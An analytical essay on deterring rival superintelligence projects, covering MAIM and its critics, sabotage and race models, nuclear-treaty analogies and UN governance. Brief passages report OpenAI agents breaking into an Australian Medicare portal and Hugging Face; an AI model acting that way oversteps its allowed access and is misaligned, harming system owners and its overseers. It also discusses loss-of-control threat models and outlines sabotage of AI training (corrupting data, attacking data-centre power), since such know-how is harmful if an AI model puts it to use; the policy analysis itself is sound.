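A state can threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project without a treaty or a Security Council vote, but the threat works only if the rival believes it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose a system of deterrence based on such threats. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

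### How the threat is supposed to work

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a government whose rival was about to build superintelligence would want to stop the project whether it expected the rival to succeed or fail. If the rival succeeded, it might learn to track every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher, or build a missile defence that no retaliation could penetrate. Nuclear deterrence would then fail, and the rival would have a decisive strategic advantage. The rival might instead lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone.

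They think the most likely route to either outcome is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of work would take a year. A three-month lead would then equal two and a half years of progress at the old speed.

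They expect a threatened state to increase the pressure in steps:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and find out what to target.
2. Saboteurs secretly spoil the training, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, or delete code.
4. Missiles hit data centres or the power stations that supply them.
5. The state attacks many data centres at once, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

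Threats of sabotage are meant to deter a government from starting a project it expects to lose partway through. Several conditions are meant to keep this standoff stable. Both sides should know the steps of escalation in advance, so that neither mistakes an attack on a training run for the start of a war. Large data centres should be far from cities. Governments should keep AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from everyday services.

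Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that rivals agree not to fortify their data centres. The precedent is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which deliberately kept both superpowers vulnerable. They think fortification would be a poor choice anyway, because building underground can take three to five times as long. They want the standoff to last only until states have better ways to check on each other.

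### A forecast and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* forecasts that states will sabotage any rival that makes a bid for dominance, whether or not anyone plans a system of deterrence. It also recommends preserving this situation and making it safer. The forecast could be right and the recommendation still bad if open threats turned occasional sabotage into a war. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney criticise the proposal for blurring the forecast and the recommendation.

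In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later assigned probabilities to the forecast, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave China almost powerless. If it did, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and, if they would, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three hold is therefore about 25 per cent.

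The same figures give a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). So the threat works as intended in three cases for every two in which the confrontation continues. In the remaining 58 per cent of cases, China never delays American development by that much. These are one researcher's guesses, and they depend on each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects retaliation.

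Whether the advice is good depends more on values. Delaney compares a nuclear war, a negotiated slowdown and an American victory. Someone who thinks nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, but people who think safety is nearly solved, or who fear nuclear war above all, will not.

### Seeing progress and agreeing where it must stop

AI progress is much harder to detect than a nuclear missile, which radar and satellites can spot soon after launch. A state might train a model at hidden or scattered sites. Wildeford and Delaney argue that even when a project is public, rivals may misjudge what the model can do. David Abecassis writes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that developers themselves can't reliably predict a new model's abilities, and that these can also improve after training.

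Abecassis also finds the proposal's argument circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. But to threaten sabotage for crossing a line, the state must be able to tell when the rival crosses it, and it may need the inspections to do so. It could instead threaten another target, such as the rival's ordinary industry, but the rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

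Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that spies can learn a lot without inspections, because security at most AI companies is remarkably lax. They add that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, so it isn't a fault of MAIM in particular. This second point is only partly right, because governments that expect sabotage when a rival sees rapid progress have another reason to hide their best work.

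Relying on lax security also conflicts with the recommendation in *Superintelligence Strategy* that developers protect their models' weights from terrorists and other rogue actors. Delaney points out that a supporter of MAIM might advise against the highest level of security, so that rival states can monitor development and, if necessary, interfere. It would be hard to design security that keeps out criminals but lets in foreign spies.

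States also need to agree on what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues would draw the line at a recursion, in which a large fleet of AIs does research with no human involvement. Abecassis, writing for MIRI, objects that this leaves almost no time to react. Companies are also automating their research gradually, so a state could move towards a recursion in steps too small to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing.

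Even METR's team inside Anthropic could make only a rough estimate of how fast the company was improving its models, and a foreign intelligence agency would normally know less.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise limits. American generals have said that the United States might respond with nuclear force to a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. If two states misunderstand each other, a small act of sabotage can show that one of them has gone too far.

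Vague limits work well against acts that a state can easily avoid, such as shutting down another country's power grid, but less well against research that is legal, profitable and a little more automated each month. A developer could be sure of staying within a vague limit only by stopping far short of it, and few would do so if they expected competitors to go further.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can monitor both, but the rule would also delay useful AI. A state that enforced it by sabotage would be attacking factories and computers that might never have been used for anything dangerous.

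### What sabotage would achieve

A state can deter a rival by making its project likely to fail, which strategists call denial, or by threatening to make it suffer even if the project succeeds, which they call punishment. MAIM relies mainly on denial. Abecassis doubts that sabotage would set a rival back much. Developers watch training closely and save copies of the model as they go. If saboteurs spoiled a 90-day run and engineers noticed a week later, they could return to an earlier copy and finish in about 97 days.

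Even Stuxnet destroyed only a minority of the centrifuges at Natanz. In the war games Abecassis has observed, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both countries continued at a slower pace. Abecassis admits this is a small sample.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training often goes wrong for innocent reasons, which gives saboteurs good cover. But this cover makes secret sabotage less useful as a deterrent, because a government that blames a failed run on bad luck learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate. To send a warning, the saboteur has to let the victim know the failure was deliberate, and so give up some of the secrecy that made the attack safe.

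Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at the American think tank RAND, raise a more basic problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue that, for a state, halting a project is "essentially the same" as suffering an attack, since it loses the project either way. The state may therefore carry on and hope that the attack fails. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the project. Halting gains nothing, while continuing is worth 10 on average, minus the money spent. If the project costs less than 10, the threat of sabotage alone is not enough to make the state halt, and the rival has to threaten punishment as well.

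Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if the threatened state continues its project. The state would have to spend money on defence that it could have spent on research, and it might choose less alarming methods. If it fortified its sites and refused to negotiate, others would have clear evidence of its intentions. These benefits are real, but they support a weaker claim than the original, which was that rivals would disable a bid for dominance before it was nearly complete.

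Any delay would also be temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that better algorithms and chips could eventually let smaller sites do the work of the ones that saboteurs can find. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field.)

### Keeping the conflict small

The saboteur also has to fear retaliation. The United States declared in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could strengthen that fear by promising massive retaliation and fortifying its data centres. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed rules.

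Hendrycks and Khoja think that escalating through steps known to both sides would give each side chances to stop. China could begin with a limited cyberattack, explain its objection and wait for an answer before doing anything worse. That is safer than starting with missiles. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect developers to use AI to fix security flaws, which could make cyberattacks ineffective and leave missile strikes as the only credible threat.

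A Chinese agency could also choose an attack that it considered too small to justify a military response and still provoke one, because the law on self-defence is disputed and the victim may judge the attack differently. Putting data centres far from homes would protect residents from a missile strike, but a hospital elsewhere could still lose records stored in them.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend threats of sabotage as self-defence because they think pursuing dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war. Rehman and colleagues call such threats "unilateral and coercive". Current law favours the critics, since training a model is not an armed attack. The moral argument depends on what the developer intends. A government that plans to subjugate its rivals has little ground to object to sabotage, but few observers could tell it apart from one that wants superintelligence for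 medicine or protection.

### Why belief decides the outcome

Deterrence also requires leaders on both sides to take superintelligence seriously. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments currently see AI training as normal business and missile strikes on data centres as far beyond acceptable behaviour. According to Delaney, influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Americans might also dismiss a Chinese threat, because Beijing has issued many "final warnings" without following through.

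Hendrycks and Khoja reply that beliefs can change quickly once the danger becomes clearer. Nuclear deterrence, for example, would have sounded absurd in 1930. They add that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so they need no new doctrine to begin.

Whether leaders choose sabotage depends heavily on what they believe. In an invented example, they think a rival has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, and that its success would do their country 100 units of harm. Sabotage would stop the rival half the time, so it would prevent an average of 10 units of harm (100 × 0.2 × 0.5). But it would also bring a 5 per cent chance of a war that does 300 units of harm, an average of 15, so the leaders wait.

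Then a new intelligence report persuades them that the rival's chance of success is 40 per cent. The gain from acting rises to 20, the cost is still 15, and they attack. In general, a state attacks when

p × s × L > w × W

where p is the rival's chance of success, s is the chance that sabotage stops it, L is the loss if it succeeds, w is the chance of war and W is the cost of war. With these figures, the state attacks once p is above 30 per cent.

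| Situation | Gain from acting | Expected cost of war | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival has a 20% chance of success | 10 | 15 | Wait |
| Rival has a 40% chance of success | 20 | 15 | Attack |
| 40%, but defences halve the chance that sabotage works | 10 | 15 | Wait |
| 40%, but threats of retaliation raise the chance of war to 8% | 20 | 24 | Wait |
| 20%, with milder sabotage that works 10% of the time and has a 0.5% chance of causing war | 2 | 1.5 | Sabotage |

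A government's decision about whether to attack can change even if its rival's project doesn't. If one honest analyst estimates the rival's chance of success at 25 per cent and another at 35, the choice between peace and attack depends on which estimate the leaders believe. Inspectors who can count a country's chips still can't measure how frightened its government is. The government may also mislead its rival, either exaggerating its fear to make a threat more convincing or hiding it to keep a planned attack secret.

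The defences in the third row take time to build. The state would gain 5 on average by attacking while the rival is still building them and lose 5 by attacking after they are finished. It therefore has a reason to attack early, which helps explain why Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify.

Mild sabotage is worthwhile even when the leaders would reject a larger attack. States may therefore sabotage each other's projects regularly without stopping either one, as they did in Abecassis's war games. Each operation seems to carry little risk, but two hundred of them, each with an independent 0.5 per cent chance of starting a war, would have a 63 per cent chance of starting at least one.

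### The "suicide region"

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that competition can keep a government from slowing down its AI project even if it thinks the project could cause a catastrophe. Tan's model has two players, and either can be the first to deploy a very powerful AI.

Suppose the AI is worth 100 and costs 10 to deploy. It has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, in which case the first to deploy gets the whole prize. Otherwise both players suffer a disaster. Their expected results are:

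| | Disaster costs each player 500 | Disaster costs each player 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −30 | −130 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −100 | −200 |
| Advantage of going first | 70 | 70 |

Doubling the size of the disaster makes both options worse by the same amount, so the advantage of going first stays at 70. Each player would rather deploy than let the other do so, although deploying makes its own expected result negative. Tan calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". In symbols,

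advantage of going first = (1 − 2S) × π × V − I

where S is the share of the prize that goes to the loser, π is the chance that the AI is safe, V is the value of the prize and I is the cost of deployment. The cost of disaster doesn't appear. In this example a player would race for any prize worth more than 12.5, though it can expect a positive result only above 137.5. If the disaster cost 1,000, the second figure would rise to 262.5 and the suicide region would be wider.

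The result depends heavily on the winner taking nearly everything. If the loser got half the prize, going first would bring no advantage, and each player would prefer to let the other pay for deployment. Tan calculates how large the loser's share must be for competitors to wait as long as a planner who cared about both of them would. In the example with a disaster costing 500, the loser would need almost 48 per cent, which few governments would find easy to promise a rival.

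The model also assumes that disaster is equally bad and equally likely whoever deploys. If one player thinks the rival's AI has only a 70 per cent chance of being safe, letting the rival go first would be worth −150, and the advantage of going first would rise to 120. Distrust of a rival's precautions could therefore make a safety-minded government race harder. Tan suggests making developers deposit money that they would lose if they deployed an AI without an independent safety certificate. To remove the distortion completely, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster, which Tan admits is impossible for global ruin.

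Most importantly, the comparison assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy. If both waited, each would get zero, which is better than −30. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable when the expected cost of losing control is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan also leaves the question of when best to deploy for later work, so the model doesn't fully measure what both sides would gain from more time for safety research.

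The model supports one premise of MAIM, that fear of a shared disaster may not restrain states that are already racing. But it doesn't include sabotage, so it can't show whether threats would work better. Tan also expects transparency to calm rivals early in a race but alarm them near the end, when a state that learns it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe AI. Under MAIM, such a state might attack instead. A frightened government could learn from the inspections meant to stabilize deterrence that it had only weeks left to act.

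### Promising not to dominate

The leading state could instead try to reduce the harm its rivals fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could.

This reassurance can prevent an attack even if it is only partial. In the sabotage example, suppose the leaders still think the rival has a 40 per cent chance of success, but now expect to lose 70 if it succeeds, instead of 100. Their gain from attacking falls from 20 to 14, which is less than the expected loss from war, so they wait.

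Patell and Guest identify two problems with such promises. The first is the power shift problem. A penalty that would restrain the United States today might seem trivial once superintelligence had made the country far richer and stronger. Damage to its reputation might also matter little if it no longer needed other countries' cooperation.

They call the second the type shift problem, because a government's character and aims can change. An adversary may trust the current president but not the next one, or may expect overwhelming power to corrupt both. Rivals have a real example of this problem in the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal with Iran.

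Some familiar ways of showing good faith would therefore fail. A peaceful government couldn't prove its sincerity by spending a large sum, because an aggressive one would have even more to gain from avoiding a war until it was ready to dominate, and so would be at least as willing to spend the money. Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow, where a state would get its assets back only if it kept its word. The assets would have to be worth more than the state could gain by breaking its promise, and that gain might be enormous.

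A stronger guarantee would be to make domination impossible, for example by building AI models that refuse to help with it. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would need to know that no secret model lacked the restriction. Restricted models might also invent ordinary technology that an army could use without them. If AI designed its own successors, each generation would have to pass the restriction on to the next, which could make it harder for people to correct a model whose goals were wrong.

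Patell and Guest therefore recommend combining several weaker measures, such as regular diplomacy, legal and institutional limits, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how models should behave. They think uncertainty makes it easier to reassure rivals. Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance of each of three steps: a decisive advantage is possible, the United States gets it first, and the United States then uses it to destroy the rival's government. The combined chance is only 12.5 per cent, so modest reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack.

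But these promises concern what a government would do with an AI it controls. They don't reassure a country that expects the developer to lose control, so they have to come with limits on dangerous development.

Other researchers at RAND want countries to become harder to disable. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, which they hope would deter conflict without disrupting American progress. This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Resilience makes sabotage less tempting once the defences are ready, but a rival may be tempted to attack before they are finished.

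### The case against racing

Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that other states understand this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions and argue that they make the race self-defeating. Rivals who understand what they are about to lose may go to war to prevent it. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its own developer if it escaped control. Even if the government kept control, whoever gave the AI its orders might be able to override the country's courts and elections.

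A country would have to avoid all three dangers to win anything worth having. If it had a 70 per cent chance of avoiding each one, its chance of avoiding all three would be about 34 per cent.

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that neither races and will race only if it expects the other to, so good verification can be enough to prevent a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

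They are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That expectation looks doubtful in 2026. Companies often train advanced models and serve customers from the same data centres, and a recursion would grow out of the automation they already use in research.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the usual picture of the benefits. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and lower two of its figures. Racing is worth less if both sides do it, because hurried development increases the danger of catastrophe. Racing alone is also worth less than people assume, because the loser might steal the model, sabotage the project or remain only slightly behind. The results for one state, with the original figures in brackets, are:

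| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 3 (was 4) | 1 (was 2) |

They stress that only the order of these figures matters. Racing is no longer better in every case, but it is still never worse. A state that held back would gain nothing if its rival did too, and would lose 1 if its rival raced. The revised table therefore justifies restraint only if a state's own choice affects its rival's.

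Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make that claim, and it can change the answer. Suppose the rival has a 60 per cent chance of holding back if the state does, but a 20 per cent chance if the state races. Holding back is then worth 1.8 on average and racing 1.4. They add that cooperation has other benefits, such as shared safety research, and that sanctions can make cheating less attractive.

It therefore matters whether China is already racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, wrote in October that China did not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. If they are right, an American race could create the competitor it was meant to beat. But China could still have a secret programme, and its leaders could change their minds quickly if they thought the United States was close to success.

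The three risks in their title are that a rival overtakes the country that started the race, that the race causes a war, and that humanity loses control of the AI. They are unsure whether a race would cause a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and leaders might do so again if they saw a rival's AI improving itself rapidly. A race would also make any crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because of the island's chip factories.

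Disbelief in superintelligence makes a preventive attack less likely, but it also leaves governments less prepared to prevent an accident. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve AI safety, alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race. If their argument persuades leaders that the danger is real, it may also persuade some that a rival's project is worth attacking. Warnings about superintelligence are therefore safer when they come with an offer of limits that apply to both sides.

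Many critics of MAIM would still keep some form of deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it deserves particular consideration if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is imminent. Hendrycks and Khoja see threats as a way to get reluctant states to accept inspections and enforceable agreements. Much of the disagreement is about whether threats or agreements should come first.

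The stronger case is for negotiating limits before threatening sabotage. If a government makes threats before limits are agreed, its rival can't be sure how to avoid an attack and has good reason to hide its work. After an agreement, the rival would know what was forbidden and could let inspectors confirm that it had complied. If talks fail, governments will probably prepare to sabotage each other's projects anyway. They should at least keep a direct line open for asking whether a failed training run was an attack or an accident.

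## Who should decide, and who bears the costs?

If governments agree to limit AI development, someone has to set the limits, judge alleged breaches and decide when the limits end. That could be the leading state, a council of the United States and China, a broad international body, or a group of companies. Any of them would impose burdens on people elsewhere, so whoever decides needs legitimacy, meaning that those people have reason to accept its authority.

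| Decider | Expertise | Speed | Accountability | Consent of those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading state | High, through its companies and spies | Days | To its own voters or ruling party | Almost none abroad |
| A US-China council | High | Days if both agree; otherwise it can't act | Each government only to its own country | Two governments with just over a fifth of the world's people |
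| A broad international body | Borrowed from states and companies | Months or years | To many governments, some of them undemocratic | The widest |
| Private companies | Highest on their own models | Hours | To owners, and to courts for illegal acts | Almost none |

A country's expertise doesn't always reach the person who decides. In 1946 President Truman put the financier Bernard Baruch in charge of American proposals for controlling atomic energy, largely because Congress would accept him. Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that Baruch chose advisers who knew little about the subject. One American war plan assumed that the country's atomic monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

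A broad body is slowest when every member has to agree. If each of 130 governments had an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, all of them would accept it only about 27 per cent of the time. Majority voting would solve that problem, but a great power outvoted by smaller states is unlikely to close its data centres.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs when Baruch presented his plan to a UN commission on 14 June 1946. He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and license the rest.

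The order of the steps favoured the United States. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans would stop making bombs only once an adequate system of control was working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned Soviet secrets and then walked out, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism, saying that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that under the plan it would have to show both immediately.

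Baruch also wanted to remove the great powers' veto over punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said in *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He feared that a state could seize one of the authority's plants and build a bomb within 12 months, which would leave little time for debate. But the Soviet Union expected the United States and its allies to dominate any vote. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch was fighting over the wrong issue, because if a great power broke the treaty, the other members could respond however they liked, including by war, whatever the UN's voting rules said.

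The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with an equally one-sided plan. States would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, the veto would remain, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. The United States would have had to disarm first and rely on Soviet courts to punish any violations by the Soviet side.

Neither side changed its position in the following six months, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*. On 31 December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice defeated it. The two superpowers had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

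A fairer sequence might not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for it to fail. Stalin was committed to his own bomb and didn't want foreign inspectors, and many American officials were too confident of their lead to worry about an arms race. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but didn't necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. Still, the one-sided sequence gave the reluctant Soviet government a good reason to refuse.

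Negotiators of an AI agreement could test each stage by asking what each side would have lost if the other walked out that day. A deal that made China declare its data centres while American companies kept training would fail this test. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does better because both governments would have to declare their chips by the same deadline.

### The unequal bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

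The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, attracted members where the Baruch Plan had failed to, and it now has 191. It recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. It places much heavier obligations on the other members.

All the other members gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Article VI committed every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

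Many non-nuclear states say the five have broken the second promise. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but all five states still have nuclear weapons more than half a century after making the promise. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Article VI contains no deadline, so the five can say they are still working toward disarmament.

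The bargain has also served many of the states that complain about it, because a country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours don't have them either, whatever the great powers do. Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit the treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, though India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining and North Korea built them after leaving.

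The treaty's members meet every five years or so to review it. In May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called the outcome "disastrous for this regime". Diplomats said the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

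Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the deadlock on a single regional dispute, as in 2015 and 2022. That dispute was probably the immediate cause, so the deadlock is weak evidence that anger over disarmament is destroying the treaty. But Iran's complaint should worry any state considering limits on its AI, because Iran had accepted inspectors under the treaty and two nuclear-armed states bombed its sites anyway.

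### What would other states get for accepting limits on AI?

The draft AI treaty would limit all new training runs, in every country, to 10²⁴ FLOP. But developers could keep running larger models that they had already trained, so the effect would be similar to that of the nuclear treaty's cut-off date. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 of these models as of mid-2025. Anyone can download some of them, which reduces the inequality, but the best belong to a few companies in the United States.

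States without frontier developers would gain the same protection from superintelligence as everyone else. Scher and colleagues also suggest attracting them with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and pressuring them with economic sanctions if that fails. The draft doesn't specify how much computing a member would get or at what price. A promise this vague could go unfulfilled, as Article VI has.

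The draft also gives these states little control over the terms after they sign. Its executive council, at first just the United States and China, could amend the treaty without other members' consent and ignore any amendments they suggest. A government might accept limits on training and later be bound by limits on running models too. It could leave the treaty only by giving up its large chip clusters.

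A fairer bargain would give these states promises they could measure. The treaty could reserve a fixed share of the world's monitored computing for them. For example, 5 per cent of a million H100s would be 50,000 chips. The treaty could also let a majority of the other members block any amendment that added to their duties.

Some of the monitored data centres could stand on these states' territory. Scher and colleagues mention moving key AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner left the agreement. An American report that preceded Baruch's plan similarly proposed spreading atomic plants among several countries so that no state would gain a great advantage if the system collapsed. Host countries would gain bargaining power, but after the strikes on data centres in the Gulf they would also have to consider the risk of attack.

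Compensation would be unequal too. If the US government seized a company's chips, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay the company. The draft includes no compensation for an Indian company that had planned to train its own model, or for a Kenyan patient who has to wait longer for a treatment.

### Who could act against a great power?

The draft would let the United States and China each veto any council action against itself. Baruch's solution to this problem was to abolish the veto, but a state powerful enough to need restraining could refuse to join a treaty without one.

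Wallace's argument from 1946 suggests a way to limit the damage. A veto can stop the council from acting, but it can't stop other governments from imposing their own sanctions or ending their restraint. Those governments most need a reliable account of the facts. The treaty could therefore let inspectors investigate and publish their findings without the accused state's approval, while both powers kept a veto over collective penalties. The UN Charter similarly requires a Security Council member to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party. Great powers might accept the risk of embarrassing findings more readily than the risk of force.

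### The UN's panel and the views of less powerful states

The UN has so far created bodies that advise and discuss. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, with no more than two from any country, and covers only non-military uses. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

In its preliminary report, released on 1 July, the UN scientific panel said that governments need scientific evidence to regulate AI well, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, said that science could not currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa,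 warned that humanity would fail to realise AI's benefits if it stayed on its present course.

Five days later, governments, companies, academics and civil society groups met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which lasted two days (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). By November, new co-chairs were preparing a second one, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Neither the panel nor the dialogue can inspect a developer or stop a training run.

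The panel could still help whoever gets that power. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible assessments, while governments need assessments that take account of political realities. He expects the panel to lose authority if it loses either its independence or its attention to those realities. A report signed by Chinese, American and Nigerian scientists would be harder to dismiss as a pretext than one from an American intelligence agency.

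Less powerful states have good reason to want a place in these talks. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only seven countries belonged to all of them.

African Union and BRICS documents say more about access to AI than about superintelligence. The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) treats AI mainly as a tool for development and calls for investment in data, computing and skills. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China and Russia, called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance and defended each state's right to make its own rules. A treaty that offered these governments only protection from extinction would ignore most of what they have asked for.

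Governments don't all want the same thing. After an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare portal, Australia wanted faster warnings. The United Arab Emirates hosts large data centres and would lose business under a halt. But governments commonly complain of being excluded from decisions. After the White House accord, Görgen wrote in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) that governments in the global South were watching from the sidelines while the companies responsible for the summer's intrusions gained authority over their own models.

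### How could a temporary halt end?

Scher and colleagues want a halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include a research field with several years of success in making AI do what people intend, wide agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They also cite a statement from late 2025, with tens of thousands of signatories, that called for a ban until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in".

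These conditions are sensible but hard to measure. A few stubborn scientists could block a consensus forever, or a government that wanted to restart could declare one whenever it liked. The treaty would have to specify who decides whether the conditions have been met.

How long a halt lasts also depends heavily on the default. Suppose that each year the United States and China each have an 80 per cent chance of wanting the halt to continue. If it expires unless both renew it, it has an 11 per cent chance of lasting five years. If it continues unless both agree to end it, the chance is 82 per cent. The draft follows the second rule, since it has no end date and only the council can amend it. That keeps the halt in place if one government briefly changes its mind, but it would also let one government prolong a halt that everyone else considered unnecessary.

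If the halt ended automatically on a set date, developers would store up chips and ideas and might resume the race that day. Lifting the halt in steps would reduce that danger. The parties could raise the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, have independent scientists test the resulting models, and raise it again only if the models met standards published in advance. States outside the council should have a vote on each step, since they would share the risk. Scher and colleagues suggest that a single, globally monitored project might eventually build more advanced AI. That would spare governments a new race, provided they first agreed on who would control the project and who would share its benefits.

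### When private groups intervene

Private groups can act faster than any treaty body, and some of what they do needs no special permission. A cloud company may refuse a customer it considers reckless, and an employee may resign or report a danger to the authorities. But even a refusal can have enormous effects if the supplier has no competitors. ASML, for example, could slow the growth of computing in a whole country by withholding its chipmaking machines. Governments should make decisions of that size, because nobody elected ASML's managers.

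Breaking into a developer's computers overrides the owner's rights and may harm its customers. In July, Hugging Face could defend its own systems against OpenAI's agents, but American law generally forbids victims from hacking their attackers in return. That rule is sound even when the danger is real, because an amateur saboteur may hit the wrong target, and whoever is attacked may blame a foreign government.

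Companies can also act together. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are planning a private standards body, which would define how developers report incidents and could start work by early 2027. The body would extend the self-regulation in the White House accord, and the people at risk would have no vote in it.

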